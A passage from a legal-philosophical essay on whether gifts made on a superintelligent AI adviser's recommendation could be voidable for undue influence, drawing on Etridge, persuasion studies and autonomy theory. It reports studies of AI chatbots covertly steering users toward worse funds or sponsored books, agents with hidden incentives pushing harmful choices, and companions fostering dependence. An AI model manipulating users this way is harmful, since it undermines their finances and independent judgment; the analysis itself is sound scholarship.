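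Courts have disagreed about whether independent advice can rebut the presumption of undue influence if the giver ignores it. Lord Justice Millett thought that she had to follow it, because the influence that made her want the transaction may also have made her disregard the warning. According to *Fiduciary Relationships*, however, the Privy Council held that advice can rebut the presumption even if the giver does not follow it. The Privy Council's position is better, because if rejected advice never counted, a recipient could rely only on an adviser who approved of the gift, and a giver could not safely disagree with her own lawyer.

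Maher and Puttick also worry about the effect of *Thorne v Kennedy*, where the bride's rejection of excellent advice counted in her favour. Someone whose lawyer strongly opposes a bargain might sign it because the warning improves her chances of escaping it later. But a person who calculates that coolly is hardly under anyone's influence. The test should be why she rejected the advice. A giver is thinking for herself if she tells her lawyer that he has underestimated her pension, but not if she says only that her nephew knows best.

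### The steps in *Etridge* and the "charade"

When a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the House of Lords requires the lender to do four things if it wants to rely on a solicitor's advice:

- write to her directly, explain that it wants a solicitor's confirmation so that she cannot later dispute the documents, and ask her to choose the solicitor
- send the solicitor the husband's current debts and the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan
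- pass on any suspicion that her husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely
- wait for the solicitor's written confirmation

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. He must explain the documents and tell her that she could lose her home and be made bankrupt. He discusses the size of her liability, what she and her husband own, and the bank's power to lend more without asking her. He must also say clearly that the decision is hers, and check whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate. He may also act for her husband, provided he sees no conflict of interest, because Lord Nicholls thought a separate lawyer would often cost too much for the benefit.

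The Court of Appeal had said that a solicitor should satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence, and should stop acting if she insisted on a transaction he could not sensibly recommend. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. He preferred a 1911 statement that independent advice does not mean "independent and competent approval". A solicitor who thinks the guarantee unwise should say so and give reasons, but should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

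Counsel for the wives argued that the system was "a charade" that protected no one, because the advice was often perfunctory and the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls partly agreed. He called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, and therefore set out the solicitor's duties in detail. But he did not claim that better advice would free a wife from her husband's influence. Solicitors are badly placed to investigate a marriage, and many wives would resent the questions. Lord Bingham expected the new steps to virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had overborne her. Their lordships accepted the remaining risk so that families could go on borrowing against their homes.

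In *Judgment*, Auchmuty (2010) rewrote the decision as an additional law lord for a book of feminist judgments. She welcomes the new steps but would have decided for three wives who lost. Mrs Etridge's solicitor explained nothing to her, but told the bank that he had given her an explanation, after it had already paid out the money. Mrs Gill's solicitor gave her competent advice, but both of them believed the charge was limited to £36,000 when it was for £100,000. Auchmuty compares him to a junior doctor who obtains a patient's consent without knowing that the operation is unusually dangerous. Mrs Coleman saw a solicitor's managing clerk, who asked her husband whether he had explained the documents and then asked her to sign.

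Judges have doubted that proper advice would have changed anything. The trial judge awarded Mrs Etridge only £2 against her solicitors because he thought she would have signed anyway. Lord Scott thought that Mrs Coleman, a Hasidic Jew, would have found it impossible to disagree with her husband. Auchmuty replies that nobody can know, because neither woman had the chance to make an informed choice. Lord Justice Lindley reasoned the same way about Miss Allcard. If Lord Scott was right, Mrs Coleman could not have refused, which is an odd reason for enforcing the charge.

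Auchmuty's argument is weaker against a bank that could not have known what happened in the solicitor's office. She concedes that a bank is not bound by what it does not know, and relies on what each bank could have discovered or done differently. Her most useful suggestion is to stop lenders from using unlimited guarantees in these cases, because no solicitor with a wife's interests at heart would advise her to sign one. A limit on the guarantee would protect a wife even if her solicitor advised her badly.

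### What a human lawyer could still do

The man in the earlier example wants to give $450,000 of his $500,000 to a charity because a superintelligent adviser recommends it. His lawyer can tell him that the gift is final and leaves him $50,000, which will last two years if he spends $25,000 a year more than he earns. She can suggest leaving the money to the charity by will, or giving $45,000 a year for ten years with the right to stop. She can do this without understanding why the adviser chose this charity, just as a wife's solicitor can explain what happens if her husband's business fails without knowing whether it will.

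A lawyer's explanation of the transaction would satisfy the 1911 standard, which only requires an independent person to put the nature and consequences of the act clearly before the giver. It would have saved Inche Noriah from the worst of her mistake. But it works only if the lawyer understands the transaction. If the adviser has designed a chain of trusts and options that no human lawyer can follow, the lawyer is in the same position as Mrs Gill's solicitor and may not realise it.

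The lawyer would have more trouble with Lord Justice Millett's standard, because she cannot judge whether the gift is wise. She can say only that it looks reckless and that she has no way to check the adviser's reasons. Her client has seen the adviser be right for ten years, so he has good reason to discount her opinion. He may also take her objections back to the adviser, which can answer every one of them. Husbands and nephews have always tried to rebut the lawyer's advice too, but they usually knew less than the lawyer about the matter in dispute. Here, both the client and the lawyer know that the adviser is more likely to be right than she is.

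### A second AI system

The obvious remedy is to consult another superintelligent adviser, made by a different company. It could assess the reasons that the lawyer cannot, at little cost and without the first adviser's involvement. A competitor would also have an incentive to find the first adviser's mistakes, although it might invent some to win a customer.

A second AI system's value as a check on the first depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives bad advice on one large decision in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one decision in a hundred. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on five in a hundred. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the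 same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to each question, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. Both studies predate today's strongest systems, and test questions have known answers, while a decision about someone's savings may not. Still, the findings make it unsafe to assume that another developer's system offers independent advice.

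A court might not care much whether a second system makes the same mistakes as the first. In law, advice is independent if the adviser is free of the influencer, and a rival company's system could meet that test despite the shared mistakes. Those mistakes affect the quality of the advice, but the presumption of undue influence concerns whether the user made the decision himself. Disagreement between the systems would help most with that, because the user would have to choose between them and may have to think about what he wants. If they agree, he can defer to both as easily as he deferred to one. It may therefore be better to ask the second system for the strongest case against a proposed gift, without a recommendation.

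The user should also put the question to the second adviser directly. If the first adviser writes the summary that the second one reads, the first controls the information the second one has. Hillier had a similar advantage when he chose Mr Goodchild's solicitor and received his letters.

### Other substitutes for independent advice

It is easier to find an adviser with no stake in the outcome than one as capable as the original adviser. The 1911 statement requires an independent adviser to be free from any interest that could affect the act, and a court can check who pays whom. This requirement protects a user whose AI adviser steers him towards its operator's fund. It does much less for the man giving to an unconnected charity, because his original adviser has no stake either, and that is one reason he trusts it so completely.

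An explanation that the user can check bears more directly on whether he decided independently, and *Hammond v Osborn* left open the possibility that the recipient could supply it. But a highly persuasive adviser could give a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation, and that explanation may not be what produced the recommendation. The user can still check parts of it, such as the charity's accounts and the tax due, and he can ask for a less drastic way to achieve the same thing. Inche Noriah's solicitor could have helped her by mentioning a will, even without understanding why she wanted to benefit her nephew.

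A waiting period is easy to arrange, and anyone can confirm afterwards that it happened. The majority in *Thorne* said that time to reflect on advice may be a prominent factor with agreements like Ms Thorne's. But Mr Pritler's long deliberation was not enough to uphold his gift, because he was still relying on Mrs Osborn. If the user discusses the gift with his adviser every evening for a month, the wait may only strengthen the adviser's influence. Waiting would be more useful if the adviser did not raise or discuss the gift until the period ended. A delay does little harm when the gift is to a charity, but it could lose a sale if the buyer will withdraw by Friday.

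Users will find the adviser's track record the most convincing substitute for independent advice. It is good evidence that the adviser is competent, particularly if someone other than the operator measured it. But a recipient who relies on it has not shown that the user exercised independent judgement, since a good record is also a reason to stop checking the advice. Ten years of successful investments are also weak evidence about whether a user should give money to a charity rather than keep it for his retirement, because that depends partly on what he cares about, and no later event will prove the adviser right.

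None of these substitutes would be sure to free the user's judgment. The most promising approach combines a lawyer who explains the consequences, a second system that argues the other side, and time away from the adviser. Even then, following Auchmuty and changing the transaction may be more effective. If the man gives $45,000 a year and can stop at any time, he doesn't have to get the whole decision right at once, and his continued payments provide some evidence of what he wants, though that evidence is weak if the adviser reminds him to pay.

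### The rules that developers give their models

AI companies have begun to write standards for how their models should influence people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells the models to change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among its aims, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out five values, including human agency and the foundational one, faithfulness to human intent. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

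Both documents leave room for the difficult case of a user who tells his adviser to decide for him. He has given a clear instruction, and after ten good years he might well reflect on his reliance and endorse it. A model could follow its developer's rules and still leave him in a position where a court would presume undue influence.

Lord Nicholls allowed one solicitor to advise both husband and wife largely because the solicitor, when advising the wife, owes legal and professional duties to her alone, and she can sue if he fails in them. A developer's description of how its model should behave does not by itself give a user that right. An operator could use that description as evidence that it tried to prevent manipulation, but it would still have to show what its adviser did.

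### Whether an adviser's good conduct could be enough

On the authorities, it could not, because the Court of Appeal rejected that defence in *Hammond*. But the rule is justified differently under different theories of undue influence, and some of those justifications are weaker when the adviser is an AI system.

On the wrongdoing view, good conduct ought to be a complete defence. Its supporters have to say either that *Hammond* was wrong on this point or that Mrs Osborn fell short by accepting so much without making sure Mr Pritler knew the figures.

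The preventive view concerns what an adviser fails to do. In *Daniel v Drew* (2005), Lord Justice Ward said that presumed undue influence is more a matter of "what has not been done", namely ensuring that independent advice is available. An honest adviser that never refers its user elsewhere has therefore not done enough. The relational account probably leads to the same conclusion, because people expect a professional adviser to refer them to someone else before a transaction of this size.

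Nobody recorded what passed between Miss Allcard and her Superior, Miss Skinner, but an operator may have every word that its adviser and the user exchanged over ten years. Lord Justice Lindley explained in *Allcard* that courts set aside gifts without proof of undue influence because it often operates "under circumstances which render proof of it impossible". If an operator's record is complete and shows no pressure, a court has less reason to presume undue influence. This is a serious argument for relaxing the preventive rule, but only if a judge could recognise undue influence by reading the record. A system far better than any human at persuasion might move someone through its choice of topics and examples, even though each conversation would look harmless.

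On the impaired-consent view, the adviser's conduct matters only through its effect on the user. An adviser could withhold its recommendation, set out several options fairly and ask the user to explain his choice before it commented. If he then chose for reasons of his own, the gift should stand. The record would be most convincing if it also showed that he sometimes rejected the adviser's recommendations. A user who has never disagreed with a superior adviser may have been sensible every time, but the operator would find it hard to prove that he was doing more than obeying.

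## How strongly AI advice moves people

Researchers have measured how far today's AI systems, which are not superintelligent, already change what people think and do. Most of the experiments concern opinions or small purchases, and the researchers were not testing for undue influence in the legal sense.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI system or a person, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people compared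 with the control group.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

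Judges would call most of this legitimate. Participants said the AI had made strong arguments and taught them a lot, so it seems to have convinced their judgment, as *Hall v Hall* requires. If some of its claims were false, the natural complaint is misrepresentation. But the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than anyone could check in fourteen minutes. Some participants may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would make it less clear that the AI convinced their judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether this happened.

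Their fourth experiment is closer to an undue influence case because it involved a gift. Participants talked either to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times the effect of the professionals. However, a gift of a few pence to a well-known charity would never call for explanation in court.

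When the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A temporary change of opinion may do little harm, but a gift made during that time stands unless the giver has grounds to undo it.

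### Eight weeks of covert argument

A fourteen-minute conversation with a stranger is very different from the relationships in the cases. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, recruited American voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

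Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

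Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and four in ten users never saw the argument, even after the researchers added prompts that encouraged people to discuss economics. But users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings saw the argument more than twice as often, and their views moved no further. A passing mention is probably a weak form of persuasion. Users in the group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

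This is reassuring about an operator that slips its opinions into conversations about other things. It is weaker evidence about an adviser whom people consult about the decision itself. The man with $500,000 in savings raises the subject himself, so his adviser always has a chance to give an opinion on it. The participants also did not trust their chatbot as Mr Wu trusted his wife. After a month, their average trust rating was 3.42 out of 5. Those who trusted it moved somewhat further than those who did not, which fits the law's reasoning, but the difference could easily be chance.

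### Following bad advice

People who ask an AI system for personal advice usually report taking it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60 per cent even when the stakes were high. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies.

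Almost all of that advice was harmless, so taking it may have been sensible. A better test of deference is whether people also follow advice that is bad for them. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which investors chose between two funds that tracked the same index. The first charged 2 units on every purchase and 9 per cent at the end, and the second charged 6 units and 3 per cent. Before any growth, an investor who put in 50 units each time would keep 43.68 units of each purchase in the first fund (91 per cent of 48) and 42.68 in the second (97 per cent of 44). The first fund was therefore better for that investor whatever the market did, but worse for someone who put in 100 units each time.

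Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose the better of two funds. That share rose to 87 per cent when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34 per cent when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers without financial training, who earned a commission for selling the fund they promoted, had less influence: the corresponding shares were 80 and 49 per cent. Professional financial advisers had more influence than the untrained advisers but less than the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that the researchers chose partly for its speed.

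In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. This made no detectable difference. The investors did not learn which fund would earn the bonus, so the warning was much vaguer than the accountant's disclosure of what he stood to gain from his client's orchard. It was closer to a standard notice that an adviser may receive commission, and such a notice apparently does little to make people think for themselves.

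In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did. Telling readers about the promotion and labelling each sponsored book reduced this only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and few readers noticed any bias.

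The researchers then let readers keep the book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. Readers could choose again after learning which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, so most of those who had kept theirs still wanted it. A court asks a similar question when it decides whether someone confirmed a transaction after the influence ended. But the experiment was a weak test, because readers gave up only a dollar to keep the book and learned about the sponsorship within minutes of choosing.

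These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the chatbot changed someone's choice. If it put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen, then about 63 per cent of the readers who chose one (38.8 of the 61.2 in every hundred) would not have done so through the search page. The equivalent figure for investors who chose the worse fund is about 45 per cent. On statistics alone, a judge could find it more likely than not that the chatbot changed a particular reader's choice, but not a particular investor's. Even in the reader's case, this would not prove undue influence, because a good salesperson also changes people's choices.

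An AI system may not need instructions on how to persuade. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave people four possible responses to a financial or emotional problem, one of them best and the others harmful to different degrees. The AI agent had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. According to the summary in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), such agents could steer people towards harmful decisions even without being told which tactics to use. An operator whose AI adviser manipulates people to meet a sales target could therefore truthfully say that it never asked for manipulation.

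People also accept wrong answers when nobody is trying to sell them anything. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments where people solved reasoning problems with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Across the experiments, 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Those who trusted AI more, or enjoyed effortful thinking less, surrendered more often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped people from admitting that they did not know an answer, and made them more confident.

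According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, instant feedback and a 20-cent bonus for accuracy raised the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign that people followed advice less when more was at stake. Someone giving away a house might still be more careful than Shaw and Nave's participants, but she would get no instant feedback.

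### Dependence in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for lost independence in actual use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025, using AI models to classify the conversations without showing researchers the text. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

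- reality distortion, where the AI confirms false or unfounded beliefs
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the AI
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that express personal values

They also recorded four conditions that might make these more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability. The list closely resembles Lord Nicholls's in *Etridge*, which included trust, dependence, vulnerability and ascendancy. The potential for disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each condition. This gives some support to the courts' practice of starting with the relationship, although it is only a correlation.

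Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at a hundred million conversations a day. Users appeared severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

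The researchers found evidence in only 0.018 per cent of conversations that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sir James Hannen imagined a coerced testator saying something similar. But these users could say it because they had already stepped back from the advice. The figure leaves out anyone who stays content with their adviser, or who regrets a decision and never mentions it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence that they had decided independently.

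Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not reflect their values. The study's main limitation for legal purposes is that the researchers examined conversations one at a time. A woman who asked for advice on one sensible purchase would look independent, even if she had not made a decision alone for five years.

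Other researchers have followed dependence over time. In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI systems that sought a relationship with their users made people sadder when conversations ended, more reliant on the AI and more willing to confide in it, even as its appeal declined. People can therefore become more attached to an AI system while enjoying it less. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI system on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Seeking advice from the AI also affected how willing people said they were to ask other humans, which matters because someone who stops asking others no longer gets their independent advice.

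AI companions can make it harder for users to leave them. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions often expressed needs of their own, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), emotional dependence on a companion coincided with signs of harm 25 times, most often growing dependency or negative feelings. Both studies describe individual experiences and cannot show how common they are. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that the lack of a natural end to these relationships is part of the problem, though they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. If they are right, companions would raise the same difficulty about delay as an adviser someone never stops using.

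People are more cautious about AI advice when asked about it than when they use it. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople about four styles of advice in a health scenario and a financial one. Participants preferred an AI adviser to give information without a recommendation, but wanted both from a human expert. They rejected any design that restricted their choice. An AI adviser built to these preferences would also give its operator better evidence that users made up their own minds. But the participants were reacting to scenarios, and people who have spent ten years with an adviser that is usually right may want to be told what to do.

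### What a test of independence would measure

Most of these experiments compare what people think or choose with and without the AI. The leading cases show why that comparison can miss undue influence. Mr Pritler's gift was his own idea, so a survey before and after his conversations with Mrs Osborn might have found no change. Ms Thorne thought her prenuptial agreement was terrible both before and after she signed it. The comparison can also pick up changes that no court would object to, as when a person changes her mind completely because she has heard a good argument.

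In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted the manipulative tactics in an AI's messages and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, across nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The number of tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. For a court that follows the wrongdoing view, the tactics are useful evidence even if they failed to persuade. On the impaired-consent view, neither measure is enough, because neither shows whether the person exercised independent judgment.

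Experiments can get closer to the legal test by varying the quality of the adviser's reasons. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), who found that people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad, so they were still judging the advice for themselves. A study built around the legal test could test whether people keep this ability over a long relationship with the adviser.

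Suppose researchers recruit people who have never used an AI adviser and randomly give half of them one to consult about money for a year. Everyone then receives £500, and an AI adviser recommends giving £400 of it to a small charity, offering good reasons to some people and poor reasons to others. Among those using an adviser for the first time, 70 per cent might donate when given good reasons and 20 per cent when given poor ones, which would suggest that they respond mostly to the reasons. If the figures for people who had an adviser all year were 70 and 65 per cent, they would be responding mostly to the adviser.

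Before deciding, some participants would also see an independent human adviser who argued against the gift. This would test whether such advice has what Lord Nicholls called an "emancipating effect", and the researchers could record whether people who rejected the warning had their own reason for doing so. Others would have to decide at once, because several of the signs of overpersuasion in *Odorizzi* involve haste. Another group would spend the year with a trusted human adviser, because the courts based their idea of ordinary influence on human relationships.

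After a month without any adviser, everyone who gave money would be able to take it back. Some people would do so because they wanted £400, so the researchers would need to compare the long-term users with people who had given without advice. If the long-term users took their money back more often, that would suggest that more of their gifts depended on the adviser's influence. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because a month may not be long enough to undo a year's habit of deferring.

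No ethics committee would let researchers run this experiment with people's homes, and £500 is far less than the $450,000 in the earlier example. Researchers could supplement the experiment by asking real users for permission to compare their conversations with their large gifts and contracts over several years. A judge would still have to decide whether a particular person acted independently. But if long-term users followed poor reasons almost as readily as good ones, courts would have much stronger grounds to presume that such an adviser has influence over them.

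## Whether a choice that follows better advice is one's own

When a man changes career, marries or has a child on his adviser's recommendation, there is usually nothing a court could undo. He may still wonder whether he made the decision or only carried it out. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, or self-rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that the word traditionally connotes independence. If autonomy required complete independence, nobody who listened to a doctor would be autonomous. Most philosophers require something weaker, but they disagree about what it is.

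### Endorsement and history

In a 1971 essay on free will, Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that he took the drug against his own will. Frankfurt contrasted him with someone who has conflicting desires and does not care which one he acts on. On Frankfurt's account, a person's will is free when she acts on the desire that she wants to act on. Someone who follows her doctor's advice, and is content to be someone who does so, easily meets this condition.

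A hypnotist's victim would also pass Frankfurt's test if the hypnotist implanted both a desire and a wish to act on it. Frankfurt accepted this because he thought it made no difference how someone came to identify with a desire. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also requires a person to identify with the influences that motivate him, but adds that he must come to do so in an acceptable way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning as examples of what would make the process unacceptable, and says such a theory must spell out its conditions.

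Dworkin requires that no influence make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes this requirement and argues that someone can meet all his conditions and still lack autonomy. The requirement is also largely circular, because "alien" is close to what the theory was supposed to explain. Lord Justice Staughton's test in *Re T* was circular in much the same way.

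In work published from 1991 onwards, John Christman asked whether a person would reject the way she came to want something if she examined it with her ability to reflect intact. A woman who learns that she loves the sea because her father told her so many stories about it will probably be pleased. If she has just bought a boat and learns that the dealer paid her friends to tell her such stories, she may feel differently about the purchase.

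Christman's test is hard to apply to a long relationship with an AI adviser. The operator may have kept ten years of conversations, but the user can't read them all. If she asks the adviser to summarise them, the evidence will be shaped by the same adviser whose influence she is examining. A rival company's system could write the summary, but she would still judge it with habits of thought she formed while using the adviser.

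### Deferring for one's own reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that deference can serve the person who defers. He said that someone normally has authority over another person if that person will act better on the reasons she already has by following the authority's directions than by deciding for herself. A diabetic who follows her doctor's instructions about insulin does so because she wants to stay well. On Raz's view, she should let the instructions replace her own calculation, because if she only weighed them against her own guess, she would lose much of the benefit of asking a doctor.

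Raz later added that the matter must be one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing an insulin dose meets this condition, but choosing a husband probably doesn't, even if the adviser would choose better. Raz was explaining when people should accept authority, not when a choice is their own, but his argument shows that someone can defer completely on a question and still be pursuing her own purposes.

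In *Defendant-sided unjust factors*, Sheehan (2016) uses philosophy to explain what goes wrong when deference becomes undue influence. On his account, the influencer has improperly worked his way into the other person's reasoning, so that she defers to his judgment instead of using her own. He borrows from Michael Bratman, who describes people as planners with standing policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. A woman trying to get healthy may crave a cigarette, but her policy is not to treat the craving as a reason to buy one.

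Bratman distinguishes acting intentionally from governing one's actions by such policies. On Sheehan's account, a wife who signs a guarantee thinking only "this is what he wants" acts intentionally but does not govern her action. The signature is her act, but she has not considered the guarantee in light of anything she values for its own sake.

Sheehan describes such a person as "in the grip of a norm", a phrase that Bratman took from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard was discussing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Many protested while they did it. They followed a norm of obedience without really believing that it outweighed the norm against hurting people.

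Sheehan thinks that Miss Allcard was in a similar position to Milgram's subjects, but the comparison is not quite fair to her. They acted against their own values, while she had chosen a life of poverty and obedience. Sheehan is more convincing when he says that she did not decide on the gifts by considering her earlier views about charity. But a soldier on patrol does not think through each order either, and Sheehan believes that the soldier has genuinely accepted the norm of obedience. He concedes that the difference between the convent and the army may be only a matter of social policy. If so, Bratman's theory helps to describe deference, but a court cannot use it to decide which kinds to accept.

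### One gift by three routes

Suppose that the man with $500,000 gives $450,000 to a charity that studies the disease his sister died of. The advice is good, and he will never regret following it. He could reach the decision in any of these ways:

- **He follows the argument.** The adviser shows him what the charity has achieved and what he would have left to live on. He checks what he can, asks why $200,000 would not be enough, and is convinced by the answer.
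- **He trusts the record.** The adviser tells him that this is the best use of his money. He asks nothing, because it has been right for ten years.
- **He responds to words chosen for their effect.** The adviser has worked out that he is generous when he feels guilty about his sister. It mentions her on several evenings and recommends the gift on her birthday. Everything it says is true.

The table gives the likely verdict on each. Raz's row combines his account of authority with his view that manipulation is incompatible with autonomy.

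| Account | Follows the argument | Trusts the record | Responds to chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | His own | His own if he is content to defer | His own if he is content to act on the guilt |
| Dworkin | His own | His own if he has thought critically about deferring | Not his own |
| Christman | His own | Probably his own | Depends on whether he would object to the method |
| Raz | His own, with no need for authority | Justified for the choice of charity, doubtful for the amount | Not autonomous, though the gift is right |
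| Sheehan, using Bratman | His own | Intentional, but his own only if it serves something he values | Intentional, but not self-governed |

The man who gives because he is reminded of his sister would have given even if the charity were useless. This is a better reason to doubt his choice than the adviser's careful wording, since a good teacher also chooses words carefully. If he had followed an argument for the charity instead, he might have noticed if it were useless. But a superintelligent adviser could also select arguments for their effect, and he can check only some of them. He therefore has a better claim that the choice is his own if he would have rejected a bad argument for the same gift. The experiment with good and poor reasons would test whether he can reject bad arguments.

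When the donor trusts the adviser's record, his decision depends indirectly on the charity's quality, because a reliable adviser would not have recommended a useless one. For Raz, that can be enough when the question is which charity does the best research. It is much less convincing when the question is how much of his retirement the donor should give up. The adviser may know exactly how the donor would live on $50,000, but the donor has to decide whether he is willing to live that way. He could properly defer on the charity and still need to choose the amount himself.

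A court that adopted Birks and Chin's theory might be stricter than most of these philosophers. Frankfurt and Christman could regard a man's gift as his own choice if he trusted the record and was content to do so, while the charity would have to prove in court that he had decided independently. The difference is partly practical, because a philosopher can stipulate that the man reflected on his reliance and approved of it, but a judge needs evidence, and the man may have credited the decision entirely to his adviser.

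### Losing agency or losing autonomy

People who refuse AI advice may still lose control of their lives. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle, and that those who reject the systems that could help will become less effective, especially in competition with people who use them. An importer who insists on working out every tariff herself may lose her business to a rival who uses AI. Koralus calls this a loss of agency. But if she lets AI systems frame all her choices, the priorities that guide her life may no longer be hers, a loss of autonomy that Koralus describes as "autocomplete for life".

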